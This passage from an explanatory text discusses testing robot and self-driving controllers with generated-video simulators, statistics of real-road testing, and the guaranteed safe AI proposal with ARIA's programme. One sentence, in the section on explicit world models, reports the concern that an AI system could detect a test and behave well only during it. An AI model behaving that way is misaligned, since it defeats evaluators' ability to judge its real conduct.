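Choromanski and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoid much of the work a physics simulator requires by using a video generator. They further train Veo 2, a text-to-video model, on recordings of robots. The resulting model takes a camera image and a sequence of planned robot poses, and generates the images the cameras would record if the robot moved that way, without calculating forces or object positions.

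The researchers used it to test versions of Gemini Robotics On-Device, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements of two robot arms. A test works as follows:

1. The controller receives an instruction and the first images from four cameras.
2. It plans a short sequence of movements.
3. The video model generates what the four cameras would see during those movements. It produces all four views as one tiled picture, which helps to keep them consistent with each other.
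4. The controller receives the new images and plans again, until the video is eight seconds long.
5. A person watches the video and marks the attempt as a success or a failure.

The researchers test unfamiliar situations by editing the first image. For example, they might ask an image generator to add a pink brush to the table, then tell the robot to put the brush, rather than the banana, in the bowl. Another version of Veo fills in the other three camera views. In some of these tests the robot reached for the banana anyway, which showed that many failures with new objects came from the robot not following the instruction.

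The generated videos contain physical errors. In one, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. Choromanski and colleagues say that contact with small objects remains difficult and that consistent videos of a minute or more are not yet possible. The cruise-control problem has a horizon of 50 seconds, which is several times longer than their tests.

### Comparing simulated and real results

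Choromanski and colleagues checked the video model against more than 1,600 real trials, using two measures of agreement. For familiar situations, they compared eight versions of the controller on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. For unfamiliar ones, they rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects and compared five versions.

The *Pearson correlation* is 1 if the simulated success rates lie on a rising straight line when plotted against the real ones, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. The *mean maximum rank violation* measures errors in ranking, and is 0 if the ranking is perfect. For each controller, the program finds the others that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and takes the largest difference between its real success rate and theirs. It then averages these differences over all controllers. If the simulator ranks four controllers and swaps only two,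 whose real success rates differ by 0.12, the result is (0.12 + 0.12 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.06.

In familiar situations, the video model ranked the eight controllers accurately, and the simulated and real success rates were strongly correlated. The researchers also compared the effects of four kinds of change to the scene on the best controller. The model correctly predicted that extra toys on the table would do the least harm, a different background more, and a new object to handle the most. The correlation was 0.86 and the rank violation was 0.06. If the correlation covers only the four kinds of change, it is weak evidence, because four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers have a correlation of 0.86 or more about 7% of the time.

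Neither measure shows whether the failure probability is right. If three controllers really succeed 90%, 80% and 60% of the time and the simulator gives 50%, 40% and 20%, the correlation is 1 and the rank violation is 0. But the simulator puts the best controller's failure probability at 0.5 instead of 0.1. The video model's success rates were also consistently lower than the real ones, so an engineer can use it to choose between controllers but should not take a failure probability directly from it.

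Real trials can correct the bias. The analyst repeats each real trial in the simulator from the same start and averages the differences between the paired results, real minus simulated. Adding this average to the failure rate from a very large number of simulated runs gives an estimate that is right on average, however poor the simulator is. Its precision depends on how often the paired results agree. For a controller that fails half the time, 80 pairs with 10% disagreement, equally often in either direction, give the same precision as 200 real trials alone. With 25% disagreement, the simulator adds no precision, and with more, it makes this simple estimate less precise. The method also helps little with rare failures that the simulator misses, because the estimate can only account for them if they occur in the real trials.

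Searching for failures requires less trust in the simulator, because researchers can check each failure in a real trial. Choromanski and colleagues used a video model to simulate a robot in generated scenes, each with a hazard and an ambiguous instruction. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot moved its gripper into a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors lying on the keyboard. The real robot behaved the same way when the researchers recreated the scenes with props. Such tests don't reveal dangers that the video model fails to reproduce.

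### Generated driving scenes

The driverless-car company Waymo (2026) has built a similar simulator on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. Waymo trained it further to produce both camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Engineers can change the car's route, rearrange the road and the other road users, or describe a scene in words. They can also turn a dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

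Older simulators that reconstruct a recorded drive break down when the simulated car strays too far from the original route, because no camera recorded the view from there. A generative model can fill in the missing view. It can also simulate events that Waymo's cars have never encountered, because Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant.

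Waymo published these scenes without any measurement of how closely simulated drives match real ones. A direct comparison would be hard to arrange for a scene such as an elephant on the road. The lidar readings are a particular concern because the model has to infer them for objects that Waymo's lidar may never have scanned.

An analyst who can simulate a rare event still needs to know how often it happens. If a car crashes in 10% of simulated encounters with a tornado, its estimated rate of tornado crashes is 10% of the rate at which cars meet tornadoes. The analyst has to get that encounter rate from weather records or experience on the road. If the figure is ten times too low, the estimated risk from tornadoes will also be ten times too low.

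### Testing on real roads

Driving on real roads avoids the simulator's errors, but measuring rare accidents this way takes a very long time. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how long in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Accidents on American roads killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/p rule, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

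By February 2026, Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. Even with no deaths, 200 million miles would show only that the death rate is below 1.5 per 100 million miles, which is not enough to show that the cars match the 2016 benchmark. The same mileage is ample for assessing more common accidents. Suppose human drivers on the same roads have some type of collision once per million miles, or about 200 times over this distance. If the driverless cars had 100, the 95% interval for their rate would be 0.41 to 0.61 per million miles, clearly below the human rate.

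The calculation treats all miles as samples from one distribution. Waymo drives in certain large American cities, so a fair comparison needs human accident rates for similar roads. Miles driven with earlier software also describe a different controller, and a company that updates often may have few miles with the current version. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) add in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that other people may adapt. If human drivers learn that driverless cars always give way, they may drive more aggressively around them, and the old record would no longer apply.

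The same paper suggests that a million safe miles would show that the failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. This is weak evidence, because a car with exactly that failure rate has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure.

### Should a safety case require an explicit world model?

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing is not enough for powerful AI systems, because tests cover only some situations, conditions change over time, and a system that detects a test could behave well only during tests. Their proposal, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. For a physical controller, this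 amounts to the model-based analysis in the earlier sections, but the proposal also covers systems in environments far more complicated than a road.

The paper ranks world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety they would provide. A learned black-box simulator, such as the two video models above, is at level 1. At level 3, human experts have audited every part of a causal model. At level 4, someone has proved that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

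Critics object that nobody can build a good enough model of an open environment. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, writes that any proof will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather work out directly what could go wrong.

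*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by a supporter of the proposal, replies that a model can be inexact and still sound. For example, a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 or 45. The machine can also compare its observations with the model while it operates, and switch to a simpler backup controller if they don't match. The proof then only has to cover the short time the backup controller needs to take over.

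As in the grid models, a sound model can be too conservative to be useful. A model in which a pedestrian may step into the road at any moment covers every real pedestrian, but no moving car is safe in it. To get a useful bound, the modeller has to exclude some behaviour, and the exclusion may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for this with the same calculation as in the simulator example. If the model is wrong with probability at most 0.001 per step, a controller proved safe for 100 steps is safe in reality with probability at least about 0.905. The modeller has to get the 0.001 from data or judgement, because the proof does not supply it. Switching to a backup controller helps only if the monitor detects the error in time and the backup's model is right.

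Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system that can carry out dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. This is plausible, but it does not show that people could audit such a model, and they accept that accuracy and interpretability may conflict when the model has to include human behaviour. Their other reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and an explicit model at least makes them visible. That is an advantage over a simulator that nobody can inspect. It is a weaker argument against road testing, which assumes that future roads will resemble past ones but does not require a description of what is on them.

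The disagreement is partly about which properties need a proof. A commenter on Dickson's post points out that a programmer can prove a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. Proving that it never triggers an unknown bug in a server elsewhere on the internet would require a model of that server and of everything else the program might affect. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, replies to Dickson that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, and says the aim is to protect infrastructure such as software and hardware from attack. That goal is much narrower than predicting all the effects of an AI system.

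Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, accepts that explicit finite models are impractical in open environments and proposes that the agent learn a model it can verify, using only a simulator. The model would include a continually updated estimate of its own error. For example, a warehouse robot might find a shortcut that its model predicts is safe only because the robot has never encountered a forklift there. The verifier should then mark the route as uncertified. In unfamiliar surroundings, a language model would write a new world model as a program for PRISM or Storm and revise it after each check. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. It builds on the latent models described earlier, whose error bounds were too loose to be useful.

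### The British programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began funding work on the proposal in 2024, in a £59 million programme that Dalrymple directed. The original plan was to apply AI to physical systems and operations, such as energy grids and supply chains, with quantitative safety guarantees. ARIA later cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialised machine learning. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that it did so because general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work to software tools for writing and checking formal models.

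ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Eight cybersecurity projects now share £22 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director in 2026, adds a political reason in the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*: countries had become less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should operate only behind such a verifier.

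None of these reasons is a failed attempt to model physical systems. The existing projects on physical applications will run to their scheduled end. In one of them, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes, which shows how much labour a hand-made world model can take. ARIA's *Funded projects* still lists theoretical work on stochastic models and supermartingale certificates as active. Ammann names aircraft and robots in human environments among the possible later applications, but the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.
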